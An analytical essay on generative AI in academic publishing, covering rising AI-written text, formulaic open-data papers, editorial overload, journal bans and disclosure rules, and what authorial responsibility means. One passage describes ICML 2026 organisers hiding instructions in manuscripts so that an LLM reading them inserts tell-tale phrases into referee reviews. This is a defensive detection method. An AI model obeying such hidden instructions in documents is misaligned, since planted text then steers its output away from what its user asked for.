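*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8 percent in 2021 to 19.3 percent in 2024 in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in papers from English-speaking ones. ChatGPT was not available in 2021, so the 2021 figures presumably reflect the method's errors, and the increases are more informative than the levels.

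The English in papers from non-English-speaking countries has also moved closer to the American norm. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) studied 5.65 million articles with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They used a language model trained on scientific text to measure how closely each title and abstract resembled those of American papers from the same field and year. After 2022, articles with signs of AI writing moved toward the American papers more than other articles from the same countries did. The shift was largest in lower-impact journals and for teams from a single country whose language is distant from English. But the measure picks up subject matter as well as style, and sounding more American may not make a paper easier to publish.

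Output has grown too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 to track researchers' output. It counted researchers as LLM users from their first abstract with statistical signs of LLM writing, and compared them with similar researchers whose abstracts showed no such signs. Users posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43 and 89 percent depending on the server, compared with 24 to 46 percent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

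Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that LLMs caused all of this. Authors in a productive spell post more papers, so they have more chances to be counted as new LLM users, and names only roughly indicate a person's first language.

A similar pattern appears in peer-reviewed journals. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025; updated October 2026) compared social scientists whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing with matched colleagues whose abstracts did not. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. By 2025 the first group was publishing 72 percent more peer-reviewed articles, which is about half an article a year, since the matched authors averaged 0.64 articles in 2022. Early-career researchers and authors from countries linguistically distant from English gained most. The average prestige of the journals the first group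 published in rose by only about 1 percent.

Publishing more articles in similar journals helps a researcher whose career depends on them, but it doesn't establish that polishing helps any given paper. The best evidence comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors can see submissions as well as published papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Pangram on the abstracts of the journal's submissions since 2021. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate (rejection without review) about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and greater use of AI did not measurably reduce the difference. This may be because language was never the main reason for those rejections.

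### Fluent prose as a sign of quality

Editors have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is one, using a standard formula that rates text as harder to read when its sentences and words are longer. Among preprints without signs of LLM use, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among LLM-assisted preprints, those with more complex prose were less likely to. The preprints were at most 18 months old in June 2024, so whether they had been published by then is a crude measure of their quality. However, referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

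Gartenberg and colleagues used the same formula but treated hard-to-read text as bad writing. The two teams therefore disagree about what the score means, although both found that LLM text is harder to read and that its difficulty goes with worse results. At *Organization Science*, the outcome depended on how much of the abstract appeared to come from a model:

| Pangram's AI score for the abstract | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
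|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15 to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30 to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably did not know which manuscripts were AI-written, so they seem to have judged the papers on other grounds. The last figure will rise a little, since about a third of the heavily AI-written manuscripts that went to referees had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise when the researchers counted. Light use made no significant difference to invitations to revise (the first two rows).

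But when the researchers compared manuscripts by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the editors' decision. This suggests that authors whose papers would have struggled anyway are more likely to use LLMs heavily, and that the LLMs did not make those papers worse. Weak papers now look weak on the first page less often than they used to. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt many of the newcomers LLMs helped to write.

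### The literature as a whole

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 for signs that LLMs had badly damaged research writing. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became unusually frequent after 2022 and 199 became rarer, but most other trends continued as before. Vocabulary did not become less varied, and the share of technical terms kept rising. Biomedical papers appeared to be converging on fewer topics, but most of that apparent convergence came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

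These results count against the more alarming predictions. They can't settle whether the papers are good, because none of the measures tests whether a finding is true or new. Hundreds of papers that repeat one another would barely change the averages for a million papers.

Peer review may also be keeping out some weak papers. Gartenberg and colleagues found that nearly all the articles *Organization Science* published still had abstracts with AI scores below 15 percent. Peer review can't explain the results for computer science, mathematics and physics, since those papers were arXiv preprints. But Gray mentions a finding that words typical of LLMs are more common in papers that journals later retracted.

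### Formulaic papers from open health data

The clearest damage is in medical research that uses public data and an easily copied method. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and its latest release covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data and extract them with free software. A researcher can then pick one factor, such as a vitamin level, and one disease, run a standard regression and report an association.

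In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers of this kind. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by 9 October 2024. Many authors used only part of the data without explaining why. Two papers studied the same inflammation index and diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the relevant data from 1999 to 2020. Choosing years freely makes it easier to find an association that looks significant.

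Twenty-eight of the papers each linked a single factor to depression. A researcher who tests 28 irrelevant factors at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect one or two to look significant by chance, so she has to apply a stricter threshold. Twenty-eight teams that each test one factor have no such obligation. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set of tests and applied a standard correction, 15 were no longer significant. Some of those 15 links may still be real, and the right number of tests to correct for is debatable. But teams presumably also tested factors and didn't publish the results, which would call for an even stricter threshold.

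Some papers nearly duplicate others. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same outcome in the same population. They found 411. The number published per year rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers published in one year examined the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle.

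Repetition can also make a weak finding look well established. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used the same survey to link low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of that survey had found that the link vanished after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful analysis had 2.

The pattern extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used trends from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the number of papers based on each of 36 health databases. For nine databases, the number of papers far exceeded the forecast. Together, these nine produced 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. Titles also became more alike. Among papers based on a US database of deaths and diseases, 69 percent had "trends"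 in the title in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2022.

None of these counts shows which papers a model helped to write. The three teams infer AI's role from when the papers appeared and how similar they are. Some of the growth must come from legitimate researchers who found a useful database, and some probably comes from paper mills.

### The load on editors and referees

Submissions to *Organization Science* were 42 percent higher in the two years to November 2025 than in the two years before, about double the increase during the pandemic. In response, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. All are volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

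The table shows that editors handled about 8 manuscripts for each invitation to revise when the AI score was below 30 percent, and about 22 when it was above. The difference will narrow somewhat as pending decisions are made. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth in submissions to AI writing, because the number of manuscripts with little or no AI text fell. That decline alone doesn't justify their conclusion, since it would also occur if the journal's usual authors had simply started using models. But Kusumegi and colleagues measured growth in output, which makes Gartenberg and colleagues' conclusion more plausible.

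Other journals and conferences report similar trouble. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) refers to journals whose processes were overwhelmed by similar NHANES manuscripts. After *Science* reported on the trend, PLOS and the publisher Frontiers stopped considering studies based on NHANES without additional research, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75 percent more submissions in 2025 than in 2023.

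### The argument from shared resources

An author benefits if a journal accepts their paper, but editors and referees do most of the work of judging it. The time it took to write a manuscript used to limit how often authors created that work.

Suppose that publishing a paper is worth *V* hours of work to an author, that writing it takes *w* hours, and that she has already done the research. If *a* is the chance that the journal accepts it, submitting is worth her time when *a·V* > *w*. Judging the paper takes the journal *r* hours, which do not enter her calculation. The least promising paper she would submit has *a* = *w/V*, so for papers like that one the journal spends

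*r/a* = *r·V/w*

hours for each paper it accepts.

As an invented example, suppose that an acceptance is worth 200 hours of work to an author (*V*), that writing a paper takes her 100 hours (*w*), and that reviewing it takes the journal 20 (*r*). She submits only papers with at least a 50 percent chance of acceptance, so the journal spends at most 40 hours reviewing for each paper it accepts. If a model cuts her writing time to 20 hours, she submits any paper with at least a 10 percent chance, and the journal may spend up to 200 hours per acceptance. If she had to count the journal's 20 hours as her own, she would submit only papers with at least a 20 percent chance. After each rejection, she can also send the paper to another journal, whose referees have to review it from the beginning.

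The author in this example has done nothing dishonest. She may have checked every number and reference and disclosed her use of the model in detail. An author-responsibility rule makes her answer for errors in her paper, but not for the referees' time it uses. The 28 depression studies show a similar gap in responsibility, since each team could truthfully report its own result while readers of all 28 were misled about how many would hold up.

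A ban on LLM text would raise *w* again if authors obeyed it, but most of all for people who write slowly in English. The Colombian biologists spent nearly 100 more hours on a paper in English than on one in Spanish, and the extra time did not improve their research. Writing time limited the number of submissions before LLMs, but it was not a fair way to select them.

### Did LLMs cause the flood?

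Critics of this argument can reply that publishers and universities rewarded volume long before ChatGPT. Many open-access journals charge authors for each article they publish, so they earn more when they accept more. Many universities count papers when they hire and promote, and some business schools pay bonuses for articles in listed journals.

Good evidence supports this reply. The number of formulaic NHANES papers had jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on November 30 of that year. Frontiers, which charges publication fees, published 22 percent of the papers that Suchak and colleagues found. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of papers in computer science and physics was growing well before 2022, though it grew faster afterwards.

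Gartenberg and colleagues studied incentives and LLMs together. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their articles in a list of 24 journals. The researchers matched 48 schools that published much more in those journals after the ranking began with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about one more per school per year than the second group's. The whole difference came from manuscripts with AI scores above 15 percent. The researchers call their measure of incentives noisy, and the effect is small for any one school. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that quotas give researchers a reason to produce extra papers and LLMs make those papers easier to write. If so, neither a ban nor a rule holding authors responsible would remove the motive.

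Publication fees explain less. A journal that accepts most submissions may benefit from the extra income, but *Organization Science* rejects the great majority of its manuscripts and still had to double its number of senior editors.

### Could AI do some of the screening?

A second reply is that AI could also reduce the time it takes to judge papers. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that would look for inconsistent methods, verify claims and perhaps assess novelty. In the example, the journal would again spend 40 hours per acceptance if *r* fell from 20 hours to 4, the same proportion as *w*. So AI would have to save referees the same share of their time as it saves authors, without making their judgements worse.

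By early 2026, more than 30 percent of referees' reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each referee's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI text contained more about theory and less about data, and were much harder to read. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the editor rejected the paper, perhaps because editors ignored them.

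This is weak evidence against purpose-built tools, because these were ordinary referees using chatbots, often presumably to finish faster. Some of the screening journals need is also much simpler than a review. Maupin and colleagues found their duplicates largely by matching title words and then reading abstracts, so a journal could catch many repeated NHANES papers with a search. Deciding whether a new and competent paper deserves a referee's time is harder to automate.

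Some journals now require anyone submitting an open-data paper to explain why they chose their question and data, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* warns that a model can write those explanations too.

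## What happens when a journal bans AI-written text?

Some editors have stopped asking authors to explain their use of language models and now refuse machine-written text. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy compared the rules of publishers, journals and scholarly organisations after ChatGPT's release and found one ban on AI text, at the *Science* journals. *Science* dropped its ban within ten months, and most of the bans in force today date from 2026.

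### The ban at *Science*

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, announced the ban in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (Thorp, 2023), he told authors that they could not use text, figures, images or graphics produced by AI tools. He exempted data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI for a study. The journals would treat a breach as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or altered images.

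Thorp's main reason was originality. Authors at *Science* sign a licence certifying that their work is original, and he argued that text written by ChatGPT is plagiarized from ChatGPT. He also worried about errors, since ChatGPT had already cited a nonexistent study. He wrote that most of the misconduct his journals handled came from too little human attention, and he wanted a paper's wording and ideas to come from a person.

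He did not explain how editors would find breaches, and one of his examples suggests they would miss many. In that example, academic reviewers caught only 63 percent of the abstracts that ChatGPT wrote for a study.

The plagiarism argument for a ban is also weaker than it looks, because nobody loses credit when an author borrows from ChatGPT. The remaining objection, which the associate editors of a philosophy journal raised on Daily Nous in 2024, is that authors submit such text "under false claim of authorship". Authors can remove the false claim by saying where the text came from. The moral philosophy journal *Ethics* took this approach in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal considers it plagiarism to pass off a model's sentences, or even a list of objections that a model thought up, as one's own. Authors may still use such material if they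 disclose the tool and how they used it.

*Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a post on the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, called the *Science* rule "much more black and white" than the rules of publishers that asked authors to name the tool and describe the generated content.

*Science* joined those publishers on 16 November 2023. As Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports, authors may now use AI to help write a manuscript if they note it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments. They must also disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt, and take responsibility for the paper's accuracy and any plagiarism. Editors may decline a manuscript if the authors used AI inappropriately. AI-generated images still need the editors' permission, and referees may not use AI at all.

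Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained that the "very restrictive stance" had been a starting point while they watched what scientists would accept. They added that the new rules reflected changes at several editors' organisations, including the ICMJE. Neither reason involves enforcement. *Science* changed its rule because opinion in its field had settled on disclosure, so the reversal is poor evidence that authors ignored the ban or that editors could not apply it. The reversal fits the narrower reading of the plagiarism argument, that acknowledging the AI-written text resolves the problem.

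By November 2026, MIT Communication Lab (2023), a writing service for researchers, listed *Science* in the guide it keeps up to date as one of many large publishers that allow generative AI with disclosure.

### An experiment at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein says he worked with Claude as a "heavy-handed supervisor" works with a doctoral student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors, approved the drafts and left the rest to Claude. The article names Goldstein as its only author and mentions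 Claude in the acknowledgments at the end.

This would probably satisfy most author-responsibility rules, because a named person contributed to the article's ideas, answered for it, and disclosed the use of a model. In *Philosophically speaking*, Linacre (2026) quotes Goldstein as saying that his goal is "to discover new, important truths" and that using AI well produces more of them. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, said that the arguments the article provoked might shape the journal's eventual policy.

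The experiment seems to have led quickly to a ban. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported the new rule eleven days after Goldstein described the experiment. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained the journal's reasoning that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge, but few ways to find out who can produce and communicate it. A correct article that a model largely wrote can therefore still fail to help identify talented researchers.

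Goldstein credited Claude in the article, so nobody had to detect its part. A ban will stop open experiments like his. An author who did the same thing without acknowledging it would be much harder to stop, and Goldstein's article suggests that peer review would not always do so.

Some editors doubt that such authors are a serious problem. In a discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Greco wrote that he had handled suspected AI papers as an editor and as a referee, and had not yet found a good one. The papers went on for pages saying very little, or had other serious faults, so he recommended rejecting them for those reasons. If all AI-written papers were like this, a ban would only let editors reject them sooner, though that would still help a journal with too many submissions.

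Goldstein's article is a counterexample, since a leading journal thought it worth publishing. Greco also suspected a model because the prose was empty, so he probably would not have noticed a good paper written by one. A commenter in the same discussion expected that, as models improve, it would become harder to tell whether a person had really thought about a paper. A ban makes the most difference to papers that would otherwise pass peer review, and those are the hardest to identify as AI-written.

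### The precautionary rules at the *BJPS*

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted its policy on 7 October 2026. The editors call it precautionary, and it stops short of a ban. The journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) "strongly discourages" authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarise other people's work and the standard positions in a field. It also discourages using AI to improve readability and organisation, because editors and referees would rather read the author's own phrasing. The more an author relies on AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review.

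Authors may still ask AI for a preliminary reading list or for code to build a formal model, and may use it when AI is itself the subject. They must declare every use in a statement after the abstract. For anything more complex than translation, they must give the tools, the dates and the exact wording of the prompts, so that a reader can reconstruct what they did. The rule also covers ordinary software with built-in AI. One of the policy's sample statements is for a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, so a German-speaking author can apparently submit an AI translation, though the editors might hold it against her.

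The policy also limits how the journal can find breaches. Editors and referees must never share a manuscript with AI, "including Pangram", because manuscripts are confidential. They can rely only on the author's declaration and their own reading. If they learn after publication that an author did not declare her use of AI, they may retract the paper.

A ban can give authors a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose a journal would otherwise publish an author's paper, but declaring heavy AI use raises her chance of a desk rejection by 30 percentage points. If she would lose 40 hours to delay and reformatting after a desk rejection, she loses 12 hours on average by declaring. If she would lose 400 hours to a retraction, and the chance of discovery is 2 percent, she loses 8 hours on average by hiding it. At a 3 percent chance of discovery, the two average losses are equal. These figures are invented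 and ignore her conscience, but they illustrate how a small increase in the chance of discovery could remove the advantage of hiding AI use.

If a detector caught one in five concealers at submission and the journal rejected their papers, an author who hid AI use would lose 14.4 hours on average (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8), more than one who declared it. Pangram did about that well in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, even against the model whose text it missed most often. Its usual weakness is that it can't tell drafting from polishing, but that would matter less here because *BJPS* authors have to declare both. A flag on a paper with no AI statement would be a reason to question the author either way. The editors have put confidentiality ahead of detection, although running a detector on the journal's own computers would not breach it.

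### Bans that cover polishing

Other journals went further in 2026, as submissions were rising. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), editors in applied linguistics and writing studies reported that submissions had doubled or tripled in a year and that some authors had completed a requested revision in one evening.

The *Canadian Journal for the Academic Mind* has one of the broadest bans. Its *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rules out any submission that relies on generative AI for any purpose. Its editors object to the technology itself, citing its energy and water use, its carbon emissions, and AI companies' work with armies, immigration enforcement and state security agencies. Such a ban works like a boycott. Each author who complies serves its purpose, even if others cheat, so it depends less on detection than a ban meant to guarantee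 that a person wrote the text. It also gives readers little reason to think the journal's papers are more accurate.

In China, some journals announced partial limits in the summer of 2026, and others announced bans in October. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范*, by the journalist 岳怀让 (2026), describes rules from July and August that mostly kept AI out of a paper's core. The journal *Consumer Economics* (消费经济), for example, let authors use AI to search the literature, proofread and polish their language if they disclosed it, but forbade them to let AI take the lead in generating or rewriting the research design, arguments, analysis or conclusions.

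By mid-October, other journals were refusing AI-polished manuscripts too, according to Sina News' *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (2026). *Wutaishan Research* (五台山研究) said it had found manuscripts with empty content, disconnected reasoning, altered quotations, fabricated references and invented historical facts. The editors of Shenyang Normal University's three journals, one of them in the natural sciences, said more and more authors were submitting AI-assisted manuscripts without disclosing it, which made the papers harder to judge. The *Youth Journal* (青年学报) had the same complaint and also argued that an author's view cannot be separated from the words that express it.

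At least two of these editorial offices adopted a ban because disclosure had failed. The remedy is odd in one respect, because without reliable screening a ban depends on the honesty of the same authors. The table compares the 2026 rules that cover even language editing.

| Journal | What the rule covers | How editors find breaches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Journal for the Academic Mind | Any reliance on generative AI | No method named | Journal does not accept the paper; no further penalty named |
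| BJPS | Strongly discourages AI for arguments, summaries, readability and organisation | Authors' declarations and editors' own reading; no detectors | Rejection without review; possible retraction for undeclared use |
| *Wutaishan Research* | Generating, rewriting, polishing or translating with AI | Checks of an unspecified kind | Rejection; in some cases limits on, or refusal of, the author's later submissions |
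| Three Shenyang Normal University journals | Ghostwriting, polishing or rewriting with AI | None reported | Journals do not accept the manuscript for the time being |
| *Youth Journal* | Any AI part in the writing, including polishing | Several methods, which the editors call insufficient | Journal does not accept the manuscript for the time being; author is liable for what gets through |

The editors in the last row acknowledge that current detection methods are imperfect and that, despite their precautions, they cannot fully establish whether AI contributed to a manuscript or to articles they have already published. They hold the author responsible for any resulting problems. So when a paper containing AI text goes undetected, the journal relies on author responsibility despite its ban. Readers of that paper are worse off than they would be at a journal that permits AI with disclosure,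 because an author who has broken a ban will not add a note explaining which passages a model wrote.

### Honest and dishonest authors

The main objection to a ban is that it burdens honest authors and doesn't affect dishonest ones. Suppose 100 authors submit to a journal, and 40 of them would use a language model if the journal allowed it. When the journal bans AI-written text, 25 of the 40 comply and the other 15 use a model secretly.

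The 25 who obey the ban lose AI's help, which was substantial for some. The Colombian biologists in Ramírez-Castañeda's survey needed nearly twice as long to write a paper in English as in Spanish. The 15 who disobey still save that time, which gives them an advantage over the 25. Readers are also misled, because the journal tells them that people wrote its papers. If it accepts everyone at the same rate, this is false for 15 in every 100 papers, none of which disclose the AI-written text.

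A reader's comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that peer review exists to admit strangers on the strength of their work alone, but a pledge carries weight only when the editor knows the person making it. The comment is about disclosure requirements, but it applies at least as well to a ban that relies on authors' word, because an editor who suspects that a paper contains AI-written text may be more willing to believe a familiar professor than an unknown doctoral student.

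How much the 15 concealed uses matter depends on how many of the 40 users would declare theirs if the journal allowed LLMs with disclosure. If all 40 did, the ban would replace 40 declared uses with 15 concealed ones, and readers would know less. But authors rarely disclose so reliably. At the American Association for Cancer Research, fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed the use of a model at submission. If a quarter of the 40 disclosed, the ban would cut concealed use from 30 papers to 15.

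To put this generally, let *u* be the number of authors who would use a model if allowed, *h* the share of them who would disclose it, and *k* the share whom a ban would deter. Concealed use is *u*(1 − *h*) under a disclosure rule and *u*(1 − *k*) under a ban. The ban leaves less of it whenever

*k* > *h*

In the example, *k* is 25/40, or 62.5 percent, well above a disclosure rate of 25 percent. At the 2026 ICLR conference, where 64 percent of submissions had a disclosure statement, the same ban would have gained almost nothing.

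This reply makes a weak assumption about who obeys a ban. The authors most likely to obey are presumably those who would have disclosed their use. If a ban deters only them, the 10 honest users stop, the 30 concealers carry on, and the journal removes only the use it could already see. A ban reduces concealment only if it deters people who would hide their use of a model under a disclosure rule but would not break a ban.

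There are probably quite a few such people. Many authors don't disclose AI use because the rules are vague or because they think polishing is too trivial to mention, and they may be unwilling to do something the journal plainly forbids. But a broad ban also creates confusion, since an author who accepts a phrase from her word processor may break it without noticing. Nobody has measured how many authors a journal's ban deters, so the 25 in the example could be 5 or 35.

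### Rules that editors can't fully enforce

Defenders of bans can also point out that journals have many other rules they can't police. When the commenter on Leiter Reports questioned the value of pledges, the post's author replied that AI policies are not the only ones that are basically an honour system. Editors seldom know whether an author has sent the same manuscript to a second journal or left a consulting fee out of a declaration of interests, yet few would abolish the rules against doing so.

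A ban works partly through conscience. An author may feel no guilt about polishing her text with AI until her journal bans it and asks her to confirm that she complied. If she used AI anyway, she has to lie to submit the paper, and some people who would leave a disclosure box blank will not sign a false statement. A ban also gives a coauthor who dislikes machine-written drafts a stronger objection than personal taste. Writing without the model takes the team more time, but it removes the risk that one of them will later tell the journal they broke the rule.

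People stop following a rule like this when most of them think it pointless or believe that everyone else breaks it. This may be why bans have found more support in philosophy and other text-based fields than in medicine or chemistry, where readers care less about who chose the words. Writing about Noichl's estimate that 12 percent of philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, the editor of Daily Nous concluded that AI writing is increasing but not yet normal in the field. A ban also requires less change in a field where about one paper in eight involves a model than in one where half do. If philosophers later decide that the *BJPS* was too strict, the journal can easily relax its rule. Tightening a loose rule after authors have grown used to it would be much harder, which is the best argument for calling the policy precautionary.

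### A ban on LLM use by referees

The most direct evidence on enforcement comes from referees, not authors. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, barred some of its referees from using LLMs in reviewing and held others to a looser rule. To check compliance with the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the manuscript files that people would not normally notice but an LLM would read, telling it to put particular phrases into its review. If those phrases turned up, the referee had almost certainly given the file to an LLM and used its answer.

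The organisers caught a small minority of the referees' reviews this way and rejected papers that the offending referees had submitted to the conference. The referees knew which rule applied to them, so confusion is a weak excuse. The other referees may have complied, or they may have read the model's output closely enough to delete the odd phrases. The count is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show how many people the rule deterred.

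The case shows that a ban can work when the organisers can hide a phrase in what they send referees. A planted phrase is far better evidence than a detector's score, because the accused referee can see it and the organisers can explain how it got there. The penalty also mattered to the referees who faced it, many of whom had months of work under review at the same conference. A journal could use this method on its own referees but not on authors, who write the manuscript before the journal has sent them anything to hide a phrase in.

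### Where the refused papers go

Some of the 25 deterred authors in the example may keep using the model and send their papers to a journal that allows it, rather than write by hand. The ban works just as well for the first journal, but in research as a whole, the same text still appears and other referees have to read it.

By acting together, editors could make it harder for authors to take AI-written work to another journal. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, announced a conference on the question. The Marc Sanders Foundation will hold it at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. The editors-in-chief of *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review*, *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* have confirmed they will attend, along with other journals' editors and representatives of several academic presses. A shared ban would leave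 philosophy authors, including second-language authors who rely on a model, with fewer places to send machine-written work.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the announcement, doubted that such a large and varied profession could or should coordinate. He preferred that smaller communities within philosophy adopt different rules without undercutting one another. His suggestion would help researchers if similar journals adopted different rules and recorded when each took effect. Researchers could then compare submissions from before and after, and replace the invented 25 with a measured number.

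## Can a person take responsibility for text they did not write?

Nearly every journal that lets authors use a language model asks them to take responsibility for what it wrote, and the editors of the *Youth Journal* make the same demand when AI text gets past their ban. Editors use "responsibility" to mean three different things, so what an author commits to depends on which one they mean.

### Blame, explanation and intellectual work

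The least demanding kind of responsibility is accepting blame. An author agrees to bear the consequences if the paper is wrong, and she can do this for text she has never read. One *PNAS* commentary contained references that Copilot had formatted and its authors had not looked at, but the authors still bore the consequences when it was retracted.

An author can also be responsible in the sense that she can explain and defend the text. She knows what each sentence means and why she believes it, and she can answer objections. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a blog post saying that if a reviewer asks what the author meant by a line, "Oh sorry, AI wrote that, just ignore it" is not an acceptable answer. Mirończuk's idea of authorial warrant is responsibility of this kind. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* combines it with blame. Its author wants people to stake some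 reputation on what they assert in public, and also wants to ask them follow-up questions and see their statements change as they think.

In the most demanding sense, people are responsible for a text only if they did the intellectual work of finding the argument, choosing the evidence and drawing the conclusion. A lecturer who has studied a famous proof can explain every step and defend it against a sceptical student, but she is not responsible for it in this sense because she had no part in finding it.

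A journal that only wants to punish false statements just needs someone to blame, because it can retract a paper whether or not the author understood it. To correct a paper, it needs an author who can explain it. If a reader finds two tables that disagree, an author who can't explain them can only agree to a retraction, even if the finding is sound and the mistake is a typing error. For an author-responsibility rule to do what editors want, it has to require authors to be able to explain their papers, but its usual wording only gives journals someone to blame.

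Partial limits on AI use usually require authors to do the intellectual work but not to choose the words. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires authors to check the model's output and edit it until the paper "reflects their own analysis, interpretation, insights and ideas". The Open Library of Humanities similarly allows help with phrasing but does not let a model produce the main argument. A ban that covers polishing also requires authors to choose the words.

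### What one may ask of a human helper

Long before ChatGPT, people signed text that others had helped to write, and one defence of author responsibility starts from this practice. Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, holds that a writer may, other things equal, have an LLM do anything she may ask a human to do, and that anything wrong to ask of a human is also wrong to ask of an LLM.

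The argument for this "simple principle" is that writers already have norms about which tasks they may delegate, and that they remain responsible for the tasks they do delegate. A columnist, for example, can't blame her assistant for an error that she published. Both points still hold when the assistant is a model, so the writer is responsible for the result even where she did not produce it. Van Oosterum would let a writer use an LLM to transcribe interviews, raise objections to a thesis, suggest cuts or do a final fact check. He would not let her use one to write an article and hide that she did, because writers may not take credit for someone else's work, and he thinks the same holds for a model's work.

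Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, restated the principle more exactly, saying that it is permissible to have an LLM perform a writing task if and only if it is permissible to have a human perform it. He dropped the phrase "other things equal" because the question is whether anything else that matters tends to differ between the two cases. The publisher John Benjamins has a rule close to the "only if" half of this principle, that its authors may not do with AI what they may not do without it.

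Delegating writing to a model instead of a person does not change who is to blame, but it removes one of the people who could explain the text. Suppose a research assistant drafts a paragraph on how a study chose its patients. The professor who signs the paper takes the blame for it, but if a reader challenges the paragraph, the assistant can say which records she read and why she left some out. A model has no such memory of the work and no stake in it. If the professor asks for reasons, it will produce some, but nobody had them in mind when the paragraph was written. The principle is therefore much stronger as an account of who is to blame than of who can explain the text.

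The principle may also be too strict. Signing an assistant's article is wrong partly because the assistant loses credit she needs for her career. A model has no career, so the remaining objection to signing its text is that doing so misleads readers about who did the work.

### Ghostwriters in law and medicine

Lawyers were arguing about research assistants before they argued about LLMs. In ICONnect's *The human ChatGPT* (2024), an editorial for the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, Joseph Weiler reports that when the advisory boards of that journal and the *European Journal of International Law* discussed ChatGPT, one member asked how using it differed from using research assistants.

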